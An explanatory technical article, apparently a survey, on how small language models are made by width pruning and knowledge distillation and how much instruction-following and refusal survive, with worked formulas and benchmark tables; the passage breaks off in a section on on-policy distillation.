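# Alignment in Small Language Models Made by Width Pruning and Distillation: What Transfers and What Is Lost

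## How a small model is cut from a larger one and then aligned

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers first train the network on a very large body of ordinary text. This produces a base model, which continues a passage fluently but hasn't been specifically trained to answer questions or decline requests. Developers then train it on example conversations and on judgements of which answers are better. This produces an aligned model, which follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. "Alignment" has wider meanings in AI safety, but in experiments on compressed models it mostly has this narrower one.

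A developer who wants a smaller model can train one from scratch, or cut neurons and channels out of a large model, train the remainder to imitate the original, and fine-tune the result. Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, used the second method at the chip maker NVIDIA to compress a model of 15 billion parameters (adjustable weights) to 8 billion and 4 billion. The smaller models, called Minitron, each needed up to 40 times fewer training tokens than training from scratch. Developers can align a model before or after cutting it, and the order determines whether the small model can inherit any alignment.

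### The dimensions of a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers with the same shape. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers. The length of that list is the hidden size, and each position in it is a hidden channel. Every layer changes the list twice. First, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, using several attention heads in parallel. Then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately, expanding its list to a greater length, the MLP width, and shrinking it back. Each entry of the expanded list is a neuron. Meta's Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, a hidden size of 4,096, 32 attention heads and an MLP width of 14,336, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

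Llama's MLP is of a gated type that Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed under the name SwiGLU. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the many open models that use it. Martra (2025), in *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*, writes the computation as

h = (xW_up ⊙ SiLU(xW_gate)) W_down

Here x is the token's list of 4,096 numbers. The matrices W_up and W_gate each turn it into a list of 14,336 numbers. The function SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. The symbol ⊙ means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry, so the gate list scales each entry of the other list. W_down turns the product back into a list of 4,096 numbers.

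A neuron therefore has weights in three places: one column of W_up, one column of W_gate and one row of W_down. To remove the neuron, a developer must delete all three. If W_up lost its seventh column and W_gate its ninth, the two lists would still have equal length, but some entries would be multiplied by the wrong partners. Lim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) write the MLP's output as a sum with one term per neuron in *Unlocking Structured Pruning for Reasoning Language Models via Attention-Preserving MLP Trimming*. Each term is the neuron's activation (its entry in the gated list) multiplied by its weights in W_down. Deleting a neuron removes exactly one term from the sum and, in Llama 3 8B, 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 weights.

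### Width pruning step by step

Width pruning removes neurons, heads or hidden channels without changing the number of layers. In the Minitron procedure, the developer first runs a small calibration set of 1,024 samples, drawn at random from the training data, through the large model and records the activations. Muralidharan and colleagues used only forward passes to avoid computing gradients (the sensitivity of the model's error to each weight), which needs far more memory and computing time in a model of this size.

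Next comes a score for every part that could go. For a neuron in a gated MLP, the natural place to read the activation is just before W_down, which is where *UltraBERT* (2026) reads it. That work takes a head's score from the head's output and a hidden channel's score from the normalisation step ahead of attention. The recommended score averages the size of the activation over the tokens of each sample, then combines the samples by squaring, adding and taking the root:

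score_j = √( Σ_b ( mean over tokens of |a_j| in sample b )² )

Suppose one neuron averages 0.3 and 0.4 on two samples, and another averages 0 and 0.6. Their scores are 0.5 and 0.6, whereas a plain average would rank the first neuron higher. The formula therefore favors neurons that are active on only part of the data more than a plain average would. But a neuron that matters only when a user asks for something harmful will be mostly inactive on ordinary text, so if the calibration set holds few such requests, the neuron will score low however important it is for refusal.

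The developer then ranks the parts by score, keeps the highest-scoring ones and trims the matrices. Neurons can be ranked within their own layer. Hidden channels run through the whole network, so their scores are added up across layers, and a dropped channel must be removed from the embedding matrices that convert tokens into numbers and back, and from every attention block, MLP and normalisation step. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), which describes a family of small models from the French company Mistral, treats channels differently. It first rotates the hidden space by principal component analysis, so that the directions with the most variation come first, and then keeps the leading ones. Both methods produce an ordinary, narrower network that needs no special software to run.

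The choice of score has a large effect on how well the pruned model performs. Lim and colleagues removed 2.3 billion parameters from Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, and tested it without retraining on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Average accuracy was 31.7% when they ranked neurons by the size of their output weights alone, and 57.1% when they multiplied that size by the neurons' activations. Scores that ignore activations can still work, though. Martra tried four of them on a small Llama model, removing a tenth of the neurons each time. Three ruined the model's text prediction, but the fourth, based on the range of each neuron's incoming weights, did moderate damage.

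Accuracy also depends on which parts the developer cuts. In another comparison by Lim and colleagues, removing about 1.5 billion parameters from the MLPs left an average accuracy of 58.8%, while removing a similar number from attention left 0.7%. Retraining does not fully make up for such cuts. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) reports that concentrating width pruning on attention heads greatly reduced the accuracy that distillation could recover. Developers often leave the heads unpruned for this reason.

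### A worked example: Llama 3.1 8B

Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, cut the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to about 4.5 billion parameters in two ways. The width-pruned version keeps all 32 layers but narrows them, while the depth-pruned version drops half the layers and leaves the rest at their original width. The weight counts below are calculated from the models' dimensions.

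| | Original | Width-pruned | Depth-pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 32 | 16 |
| Hidden size | 4,096 | 3,072 | 4,096 |
| MLP width | 14,336 | 9,216 | 14,336 |
| Attention heads | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Weights per layer | 218 million | 116 million | 218 million |
| Weights in all layers | 6.98 billion | 3.72 billion | 3.49 billion |
| Embedding weights | 1.05 billion | 0.79 billion | 1.05 billion |
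| Total | 8.03 billion | 4.51 billion | 4.54 billion |

Most of the weights removed come from the MLPs. In the original model, the three MLP matrices of a layer hold 3 × 4,096 × 14,336 weights, or 176 million of the layer's 218 million. After width pruning they hold 3 × 3,072 × 9,216, or 85 million. Pruning cuts the hidden size by 25% and the MLP width by 36%, and because the two cuts multiply, the MLPs lose more than half their weights. Attention loses only a quarter of its weights, all because of the narrower hidden size.

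For the depth-pruned version, Sreenivas and colleagues removed a continuous block, layers 16 to 31. This left accuracy at 59.5% on Winogrande, a commonsense test with two options per question. Removing 16 layers chosen by their individual importance left it at 50%, which is chance. The depth-pruned model runs at 2.7 times the original's speed and the width-pruned one at 1.8 times, but the width-pruned model had a lower loss (prediction error) throughout retraining. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) later tested the depth-pruned model and found that, even after retraining on 94 billion tokens, it retained 49.2% of the original's score on school mathematics and 34.3% on short programming tasks.

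*Small LLMs* (2026) also found that width pruning worked better than depth pruning. With half the parameters removed and 50 billion tokens of retraining, the width-pruned model reached a loss of 2.47 and the depth-pruned model 2.54. The preference for width is not universal, however. In *Bielik-Minitron-7B*, Kinas, Ociepa and colleagues (2026) compressed a Polish model from 11 billion to 7.35 billion parameters by cutting both layers and MLP width. They rejected a candidate with a much narrower MLP because its training was unstable, although they describe the loss curves of all three candidates they plotted as smooth.

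### Knowledge distillation

Trimming leaves a network whose parts no longer fit together, and it predicts text badly until further training repairs it. The usual repair is knowledge distillation. The original model acts as the teacher and the pruned one as the student. Both read the same text, and training adjusts the student until its probabilities for the next token match the teacher's. The measure of mismatch is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

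KL(p‖q) = Σ_v p(v) · ln( p(v) / q(v) )

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, where p(v) is the teacher's probability for that token and q(v) is the student's. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Training minimises the average divergence over all positions in the text.

An invented example with a three-token vocabulary shows the arithmetic. The prompt is a harmful request, and the table gives each model's probabilities for the first word of the reply.

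| First word | Aligned teacher | Base teacher | Student X | Student Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Sure | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Here | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Student X's divergence from the aligned teacher is 0.90 ln(0.90/0.30) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.40) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.30) = 0.989 − 0.104 − 0.090 = 0.795. Student Y, which usually refuses, has a divergence of only 0.037, so training would move X towards Y. With the base teacher, X's divergence is 0.117 and Y's is 1.151, so training with the same formula would move a student away from refusing. Because distillation copies the teacher's probabilities, the student becomes as likely to refuse as the teacher.

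"Forward" means that the teacher's probabilities weight the sum, so the student is penalised most for giving low probability to tokens that the teacher considers likely. Reverse KL weights by the student's probabilities instead. Muralidharan and colleagues compared these and other measures and found forward KL best for pruned base models, though they noted work that favours reverse KL in instruction tuning. They also got the best results by training on the distillation loss alone, without the usual loss on the actual next token. The distillation loss roughly indicates how much damage pruning does. When they width-pruned their 15-billion-parameter model to about 8 billion, the divergence was 6.33 immediately after pruning and 0.37 after 1.8 billion tokens of distillation.

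Matching probabilities requires access to the teacher's internal outputs. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this open-box distillation, and uses the term closed-box distillation when the student trains only on the teacher's written answers. In another variant, on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. *ShortOPD* (2026) applies this method to pruned models.

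### Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with good answers. For a prompt x and an answer y, the loss is

L_SFT = −ln π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer, which is the product of its probabilities for the answer's tokens. Lowering the loss makes the answer more likely. To teach refusal by this method, a developer includes harmful prompts whose recorded answer is a refusal. Harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, with helpful answers, teach the model where refusal should stop.

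Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the form that most later variants build on, DPO:

L_DPO = −ln σ( β ln[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β ln[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

The better answer is y_w and the worse one is y_l. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, normally after SFT. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from the reference. At the start, both ratios equal 1 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, then with β = 0.1 the expression inside σ becomes 0.139 and the loss falls to 0.626. The formula has no term for safety, so a model learns to refuse from DPO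 only if the pairs include harmful requests for which refusal is the better answer.

For alignment, Sreenivas and colleagues used reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), a method related to DPO. Liu and colleagues had the model write two new answers to each prompt during training and used a separate reward model to choose between them. They found that this worked better than using a fixed set of answer pairs.

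### Three routes to a small aligned model

Developers combine these steps in three main ways. In route A, the developer prunes and distils a base model, then aligns the small model. In route B, the developer prunes an already aligned model, then repairs it. In route C, the developer skips pruning and trains a separate small model on an aligned teacher's answers.

The Llama example followed route A. Meta's training data is private, so Sreenivas and colleagues first adapted the base teacher to their own data by training it on about 100 billion tokens. They pruned it and distilled on 94 billion tokens to produce a small base model. They then aligned this model with SFT on mathematics and code, SFT on instructions, and two rounds of RPO. The small model inherited knowledge and command of language from the larger one, which may well make the later fine-tuning easier, but it could not inherit alignment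 because the larger model had almost none. Martra's measurements show how little alignment base models start with, as the base versions of Llama 3.2 1B and 3B scored 10.4% and 9.4% on IFEval, a test of instruction-following.

Retention figures from Route A are also easy to misread. Retention is the compressed model's score divided by the original's on the same test. Kinas and colleagues report an overall retention of 90.1% for their Polish model, based on benchmark scores for the aligned versions of both models. After distillation, the small model had its own SFT on about 20 million examples, preference training on 114,000 pairs, and reinforcement learning (training by reward on tasks with checkable answers). The 90.1% is a fair description of the finished model, but it does not show how much of the original's performance survived the pruning.

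Only routes B and C can pass alignment on from the larger model. Route B does this directly, because the small model starts with weights that alignment training has already shaped. Muralidharan and colleagues suggested that pruning an aligned model and retraining it on part of its alignment data may be enough. They inferred this from experiments on successive phases of base-model training and did not test it on an aligned model. Lim and colleagues follow route B without the repair, using finished reasoning models directly after pruning them.

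Route C trains the student on text generated by the teacher, so the student can have any architecture and the developer doesn't need access to the teacher's weights. *Efficient Long CoT Reasoning in Small Language Models* (2025) is an example that uses SFT on reasoning derived from a larger model, followed by DPO, though its aim was to shorten reasoning rather than to teach refusal. What the student learns depends on the prompts, because if none of them is harmful, the teacher's answers contain no refusals to imitate.

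Real projects mix the routes. Liu and colleagues pruned and distilled as in route A, but during SFT they trained the small models to match the output probabilities of Mistral Medium 3, a larger aligned model. Students were substantially better when their teacher had been through preference optimisation rather than SFT alone, and they kept this advantage after their own preference training. So a model pruned from a base model can still get part of its alignment from a teacher. In an earlier stage, replacing a base teacher with an aligned one improved the students' mathematics and code. The published results cover abilities like these and the quality of conversation, but not refusal rates.

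### What the main tests measure

The most common test of instruction-following is IFEval, introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). Each of its 541 prompts contains one or more instructions that a program can check, drawn from 25 types such as a minimum number of words, a required keyword or a ban on commas. Strict scoring checks the answer as written. Loose scoring also accepts an answer that passes after the program removes formatting marks or an opening or closing line. Either method can count whole prompts or single instructions, which gives four versions of the score. On the same answers, GPT-4 scored 76.9% with strict scoring of whole prompts and 85.4% with loose scoring of single instructions. Sreenivas and colleagues report an average of all four versions, so their figures cannot be compared directly with a strict score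 from elsewhere. IFBench, which *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) lists among the successors to IFEval, adds newer and harder constraints.

IFEval checks whether a response meets formal requirements, such as a set word count, and doesn't measure harm. A model that gave bomb-making instructions in exactly the required number of words would pass. Misuse-refusal tests measure the share of plainly harmful requests that a model declines. A model that declined everything would get a perfect score, so careful studies add an over-refusal test made of harmless requests that look harmful, such as how to kill a process on a computer. The two rates need to be read together because a compressed model can improve on one just by refusing more or fewer requests of every kind.

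General ability scores cannot replace tests of instruction following and refusal. *UniComp* (2026), a comparison of pruning, distillation and quantization (storing weights at lower precision), found that compressed models could pass performance benchmarks while safety, privacy or fairness worsened unpredictably. Even the full set of instruction and refusal tests omits much of what people mean by alignment, including whether a model is honest about what it does not know and how it behaves when it uses software tools over many steps.

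## Experiments on width pruning without retraining

Training a model after pruning repairs it but also changes its behaviour, so researchers have to test the model before that training to see how pruning alone affects alignment. Martra did this with Llama 3.2 1B and 3B. The study is best known for finding that pruning improved instruction-following in base models, but an appendix repeats the experiment on one aligned model, where instruction-following fell steeply.

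### How Martra chose the neurons

Martra removed neurons only from the MLPs, took the same share from every layer and left attention alone. The score for each neuron, called peak-to-peak magnitude (PPM), is the range of its incoming weights:

score_j = (max W_gate,j + |min W_gate,j|) + (max W_up,j + |min W_up,j|)

Here W_gate,j and W_up,j are the neuron's columns in the two matrices that feed it. If the gate weights run from −0.3 to 0.5 and the up weights from −0.2 to 0.4, the score is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. Pruning removes the neurons with the lowest scores. In the 1B model a neuron has 4,096 incoming weights, and the score depends on only four of them. The score does not use the outgoing weights in W_down. It also uses no calibration text, so it does not measure how often a neuron is active.

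PPM, a range-based score, did best of the four scores in Martra's trial on the 1B model. The trial measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Removing a tenth of the neurons using PPM more than tripled perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 5.4 to 17.9. Using the other three scores raised it to between 407 and 1,523. The trial included no method that uses activations.

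In the main experiment, Martra tests seven versions of each base model on 13 benchmarks, from the intact model to one with 60% of its neurons removed. Martra compares the two models by expansion ratio, the MLP width divided by the hidden size. This ratio starts at 4.0 in the 1B model and 2.67 in the 3B. Reaching 2.4, which Martra treats as the best balance, requires removing 40% of the neurons in the 1B model but only 10% in the 3B.

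### Base models: knowledge falls and IFEval rises

The table shows results for three of the 13 benchmarks. MMLU consists of exam questions with four options, so guessing scores about 0.25. For IFEval, the table shows the strict score.

| Neurons removed | 1B: IFEval | 1B: MMLU | 1B: LAMBADA perplexity | 3B: IFEval | 3B: MMLU | 3B: LAMBADA perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.104 | 0.311 | 5.75 | 0.094 | 0.561 | 3.95 |
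| 10% | 0.142 | 0.251 | 20.6 | 0.131 | 0.433 | 6.11 |
| 20% | 0.128 | 0.266 | 33.1 | 0.122 | 0.291 | 8.16 |
| 30% | 0.181 | 0.261 | 55.7 | 0.153 | 0.231 | 14.7 |
| 40% | 0.152 | 0.269 | 90.4 | 0.165 | 0.259 | 51.0 |
| 50% | 0.153 | 0.261 | 428 | 0.163 | 0.256 | 241 |
| 60% | 0.137 | 0.255 | 2,941 | 0.133 | 0.259 | 5,960 |

The models lose knowledge quickly as they are pruned. The 1B model is at chance on MMLU after the first cut, and the 3B model is close to chance after the second. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 3B model drops from 0.268 to 0.142 with 10% of its neurons removed and to 0.018 with 40% removed. Martra reports that at the 2.4 ratio the two models keep 86% and 77% of their MMLU scores, but they could get much of that by guessing. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, correct for this by subtracting the chance score from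 both the pruned and original scores before dividing the first by the second. By that formula, the 1B model retains 31% of its MMLU ability and the 3B model 59%.

IFEval scores, by contrast, rise at the 2.4 ratio, by 4.8 points in the 1B model and 3.7 in the 3B. Martra also reports these as relative gains of 46% and 39%, which look large because the starting scores are so low. Of 541 prompts, the 1B model passes 56 before pruning and 82 after, and the 3B model passes 51 before and 71 after. Sampling noise probably doesn't explain all of the increase, since every pruned version of both models scores higher than its original. Martra suggests that pruning may act as regularisation, removing spurious patterns that the model memorised in training.

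The bottom row of the table makes that hard to believe. Removing 60% of the neurons raises perplexity on LAMBADA to about 500 times the original for the 1B model and about 1,500 times for the 3B model, yet both still score higher on IFEval than when they were intact. Martra writes in *Model Card for oopere/pruned60-llama-1b* that the pruned 1B model is "not intended to be used directly" and needs fine-tuning first. IFEval is not measuring instruction-following at this end of its scale, since a model in that state outscores the original.

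Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, pruned aligned Llama models and flagged highly repetitive IFEval answers. At a pruning ratio of 50%, between half and 70% of the answers were highly repetitive, compared with 9% for the intact model, but the IFEval score was still about 0.3. This score averages strict and loose scoring, so it runs higher than a strict score like Martra's, but it shows that a badly broken model can still score above zero.

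Some IFEval instructions are easy to satisfy by accident. A model that keeps repeating the same text will often reach a minimum word count, and its output may well contain no commas. This explanation is untested because neither study breaks the scores down by type of instruction, but it fits the data better than an improvement in instruction-following does.

### The TruthfulQA scores

A second score, from TruthfulQA, rises as the base models deteriorate. The benchmark consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, and researchers usually score it in two ways. MC1 is the fraction of questions on which the model gives the highest probability to the single correct option. MC2 is the total share of probability that the model gives to the true options.

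MC2 can rise while MC1 stays the same. Suppose a question has two true and two false options, and the intact model gives the true options probabilities of 0.20 and 0.10 and the false ones 0.60 and 0.10. Its MC2 is 0.30, and it fails MC1 because its most probable answer is false. If pruning then flattens the probabilities to 0.24 and 0.21 for the true options and 0.31 and 0.24 for the false ones, MC2 rises to 0.45, but the model still fails MC1 because the same false answer is the most probable.

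Martra's data follow this pattern. Removing 60% of neurons from the 1B model raises MC2 from 0.377 to 0.466 but barely changes MC1, which goes from 0.234 to 0.238. In the 3B model, MC2 rises from 0.392 to 0.457 and MC1 falls from 0.250 to 0.239. Across the seven versions of the 3B model, MC2 and MMLU have a correlation of −0.864, so MC2 tends to rise as knowledge falls. In the current version of the paper, Martra interprets the rise in MC2 as a scoring effect and warns against using MC2 alone to judge compressed models. Abstracts of earlier versions presented the rise as better truthfulness, and other websites still carry that text.

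### The aligned model loses its advantage

In the appendix, Martra applies the same cuts to Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, the aligned version of the 1B model, and reports results with 40% and 60% of the neurons removed. Because the base model went through identical cuts, the difference between the two models shows how much of the effect of alignment training is left. The last column of the table gives this difference as the aligned model's score minus the base model's. The paper doesn't give the differences after the 40% cut, so they are calculated here from its scores.

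| Test | Neurons removed | Base model | Aligned model | Gain from alignment training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0% | 0.104 | 0.364 | +26.0 |
| IFEval | 40% | 0.152 | 0.146 | −0.6 |
| IFEval | 60% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K | 0% | 0.066 | 0.339 | +27.3 |
| GSM8K | 40% | 0.021 | 0.017 | −0.4 |
| MMLU | 0% | 0.311 | 0.456 | +14.5 |
| MMLU | 40% | 0.269 | 0.261 | −0.8 |

Before pruning, the aligned model passes 197 of the 541 IFEval prompts and the base model passes 56, a difference of 26 percentage points. After the 40% cut, the aligned model passes 79 and the base model passes 82, a difference of −0.6 points. The sampling error on this difference is about two points, so it is indistinguishable from zero, though a remaining gain of three or four points would also be hard to detect. Even if a gain of that size remains, pruning has removed nearly all of the original difference.

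A base model that never had alignment training reaches the same IFEval score as the aligned model after the same cut. The aligned model's 40% retention (0.146 of an original 0.364) therefore does not show that two-fifths of its instruction-following survived. Most studies of pruned aligned models do not put the base model through the same process. Without that comparison, readers can mistake a score at the bottom of the test's scale for inherited behaviour.

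### Where the lost behaviour was stored

Martra proposes that instruction tuning stores its changes in neurons with small weight ranges, which PPM removes first, while the base model's abilities are in neurons with large ranges. Pruning would then remove these changes and leave the original model's instruction-following in place. If that were right, a developer could perhaps protect alignment just by using a different score to rank neurons.

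A simpler explanation is that pruning damaged the whole model. Removing 40% of the MLP neurons deletes about 322 million weights, or 26% of the model. If pruning had removed only what alignment training added, the result should resemble the intact base model, which scores 0.066 on GSM8K and 0.311 on MMLU. The pruned aligned model scores well below that, at 0.017 and 0.261. It instead resembles the pruned base model, as expected if pruning had reduced both to floor-level scores on every test.

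These numbers are consistent with both the storage hypothesis and general damage, but general damage requires fewer assumptions. The storage hypothesis could explain them because Martra also suggests that factual knowledge sits in neurons with small ranges. But nearly everything the tests measure would then have to sit in those neurons, and the only evidence for what remains in the others is an IFEval score of about 0.15, which a broken model can also reach.

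The appendix lacks two measurements that could help separate them. One is a neuron-by-neuron comparison of the base and aligned models' weights, to check whether the largest changes fall in the neurons with small ranges. The other is a test of smaller cuts, of 10% or 20%, which might show whether instruction-following disappears before or after mathematics.

Martra tested only one aligned model with one pruning score, and left out the aligned 3B model for lack of computing power. None of the 13 benchmarks measures refusal. The intact model's IFEval score of 0.364 looks low, since Dhoka and colleagues measured 0.45 for the same model on 300 of the prompts. They used the model's own chat format, while Martra kept the test software's default settings, which may explain part of the difference.

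### Lighter cuts and better scores

Larger aligned models keep some instruction-following after moderate cuts. Salim and colleagues pruned both attention heads and MLP neurons, again without retraining in this part of the study. To estimate how much the model's error would change if a weight were zero, they multiplied each weight by the gradient of the error, then added up the results for each head or neuron. Pruning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at a 30% ratio lowered its IFEval score from 0.74 to 0.41.

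From this and similar curves, Salim and colleagues conclude that instruction-following is the first ability to collapse. However, their knowledge and reasoning tests are all multiple-choice, while their instruction tests require the model to write an answer. Pruning can spoil a written answer without removing the knowledge behind it. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes a model that was asked when the Azores were discovered. It answered "Around 1427" before pruning and "the 15th century" afterwards, yet the pruned model still picked the exact date from a list. In some cases, the right answer still appears if the pruned model makes several attempts. An ability tested through writing will therefore tend to look more fragile than one tested through multiple choice.

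GSM8K also requires written answers, and a wider sweep by Salim and colleagues allows a fairer comparison. They pruned an aligned Llama model twice, calculating the pruning scores once on text from books and once on mathematics problems from the GSM8K training set. The IFEval column again shows the average of strict and loose scores.

| Pruning ratio | Books: IFEval | Books: GSM8K | Mathematics: IFEval | Mathematics: GSM8K |
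|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.764 | 0.723 | 0.764 | 0.723 |
| 10% | 0.702 | 0.187 | 0.709 | 0.708 |
| 20% | 0.642 | 0.077 | 0.644 | 0.630 |
| 30% | 0.532 | 0.042 | 0.546 | 0.506 |
| 40% | 0.403 | 0.020 | 0.377 | 0.369 |
| 50% | 0.281 | 0.015 | 0.309 | 0.196 |

With books as the calibration text, mathematical ability fails first. At a 10% pruning ratio, the model keeps 92% of its IFEval score but only 26% of its GSM8K score. With mathematics problems as the calibration text, the two scores decline at similar rates. The order in which abilities fail therefore depends heavily on the data used to choose what to cut, and instruction-following does not always fail first.

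The IFEval scores are almost the same for both calibration sets. At a 30% pruning ratio the model scores about 0.54, roughly halfway between the intact model and the broken one at 50%. Some of the aligned behaviour has probably survived, unlike in Martra's 1B model. Salim and colleagues did not prune a base model for comparison, so how much survived is uncertain.

The choice of which parts to remove can matter more than the size of the cut. *WIDE* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared several pruning methods on Qwen3-14B and reported the average of IFEval, GSM8K and a programming test. The intact model averaged 84.8. After a 25% cut and before any recovery tuning, a width-pruning method called DDP averaged 73.2, or 86% of the original, while three methods that remove layers or parts of layers averaged between 4.3 and 5.9. DDP still averaged 52.2 after a 50% cut.

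DDP uses gradient training to learn which parts to keep, and Hu and colleagues trained it on instruction data, whereas PPM uses four weights per neuron and no data. The model is also more than ten times the size of Martra's. Either difference could explain why so much more survived, and the average does not show how much of the remaining score comes from IFEval. Still, the result shows that width pruning without retraining does not have to destroy an aligned model's ability to carry out written tasks.

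### Refusal

The studies by Martra, by Salim and colleagues, and by Hu and colleagues did not test refusal. The closest evidence comes from depth pruning. Dhoka and colleagues removed between two and seven layers from four aligned models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters and tested each one on 100 unsafe and 100 harmless prompts from XSTest, a test of refusal and over-refusal. The models refused between 66% and 97% of the unsafe prompts before pruning and between 29% and 51% immediately afterwards.

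When Dhoka and colleagues removed two of the 16 layers from Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, the aligned model that Martra width-pruned, it kept 43% of its IFEval score and 7% of its GSM8K score. Dhoka and colleagues cite Martra for the claim that width pruning can leave instruction-following intact, but that result is for the base models. The aligned 1B model kept 40% of its IFEval score after width pruning, close to the 43% it kept after layer removal.

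The combined safety score used in these experiments understates the loss of refusal. It averages the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered, so a model that never refuses still gets 0.5. On this score, the four models retained 75% to 85% of their original results. After correction for the 0.5 floor, they retained 29% to 64%.

Some of the lost refusals may reflect incoherence rather than more willingness to help with harmful requests. Dhoka and colleagues counted a refusal when one of 27 set phrases appeared near the start of the answer, a method that agreed with a human reader on 92% of a sample. A garbled reply contains no such phrase, so it counts as a failure to refuse even if it would be useless to someone planning harm. Dhoka and colleagues did not check whether the answers to unsafe prompts contained anything dangerous. Their results show that refusals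 became much rarer after layers were removed, but not how much more the models helped with harmful requests.

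## Experiments on retraining a pruned model from its original

Martra tested pruned models without retraining them, but developers rarely release a model in that state. If the original model was aligned, a developer can use it as the teacher and try to train the lost behaviour back into the pruned model, the student. The results depend heavily on whose text the student trains on and which prompts the developer includes.

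### How much ability repeated sampling can find

*ShortOPD*, by researchers at ByteDance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, reports the effects of removing 4 of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an aligned model. The researchers let the pruned model attempt each task up to 64 times and counted its best attempt. In the table, MATH-500 is a set of harder mathematics problems and HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks. MT-Bench consists of chat questions, and another model grades the answers from 1 to 10.

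| Test | Original, one attempt | Pruned, one attempt | Pruned, best of 8 | Pruned, best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.1 | 49.0 | 80.1 | 91.2 |
| MATH-500 | 89.4 | 17.7 | 40.5 | 58.6 |
| HumanEval | 75.0 | 2.7 | 8.4 | 20.1 |
| MT-Bench | 6.95 | 2.19 | 4.27 | 5.88 |

With 64 attempts per problem, the pruned model solves more of GSM8K than the original does with one. The researchers conclude that good answers are "demoted, not erased". On its usual settings, a language model favours the token to which it assigns the highest probability. If pruning moves the right token from first place to third, the model will usually write something else and continue from that mistake. Random sampling still picks the right token occasionally, and some of those attempts reach the right answer.

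The GSM8K comparison favors the pruned model, because the original had only one attempt. *The Benchmark Illusion* makes a fairer comparison on short factual questions, using Qwen3-8B with half of its individual weights set to zero. Pruning lowered single-answer accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%. When both models had ten attempts, the share of questions answered correctly at least once barely changed, from 57.0% to 56.3%. For some questions, the pruned model could no longer write the right answer but could still pick it from a list. The first token of the right answer to these questions had a median rank of 3.5. Smaller Qwen3 models more often lost the ability to pick the answer from a list as well.

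Larger cuts seem to erase abilities. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, gave original and pruned models the same number of attempts, up to 2,048 per mathematics problem and 512 per programming task. They pruned four ordinary models and three mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel MLPs. In two of the mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and GLM-4.7-Flash, removing half the MLP width left 48.4% and 18.8% of the original coverage (the share of problems solved at least once), respectively. Removing half the layers left 9.4% and 5.4%.

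Song and Zheng also found that pruning made some problems far harder than the average loss of accuracy would suggest. If it had made every problem harder by the same factor, one of these models with 40% of its MLP width removed would have solved about 92% of a set of 30 competition problems at least once, but it solved 63%.

None of these studies sampled refusals, where demotion would matter more. A right answer that appears once in 64 attempts is still useful to someone who can check it, but a refusal that rare protects nobody, because the person asking can ignore it and try again. Recovery training therefore has to make refusal the most likely response again.

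### Four kinds of recovery training

For the main experiment in *ShortOPD*, the researchers removed 9 of the 36 layers, about a quarter of the parameters. They trained copies of the pruned model in four ways, each for 710 steps on the same mixture of mathematics, code and general prompts:

- **SFT on reference answers** uses the answers that came with the prompts, so the original model plays no part.
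- **SFT on teacher answers** uses answers that the original model wrote.
- **Token-level distillation on fixed text** uses the reference answers again, but the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every next token, measured by forward KL.
- **On-policy distillation** has the student write its own answers, and the teacher supplies its probabilities at every position in them.

The three methods that use fixed text have a common weakness. A pruned model makes mistakes that the training text does not contain, and after an early mistake it has to continue from a passage unlike anything it trained on. On-policy distillation trains the student on exactly those passages. Its loss is

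L = average over prompts x and student answers y of (1/|y|) Σ_t D(p_t, q_t)

D(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), with m = ½(p + q)

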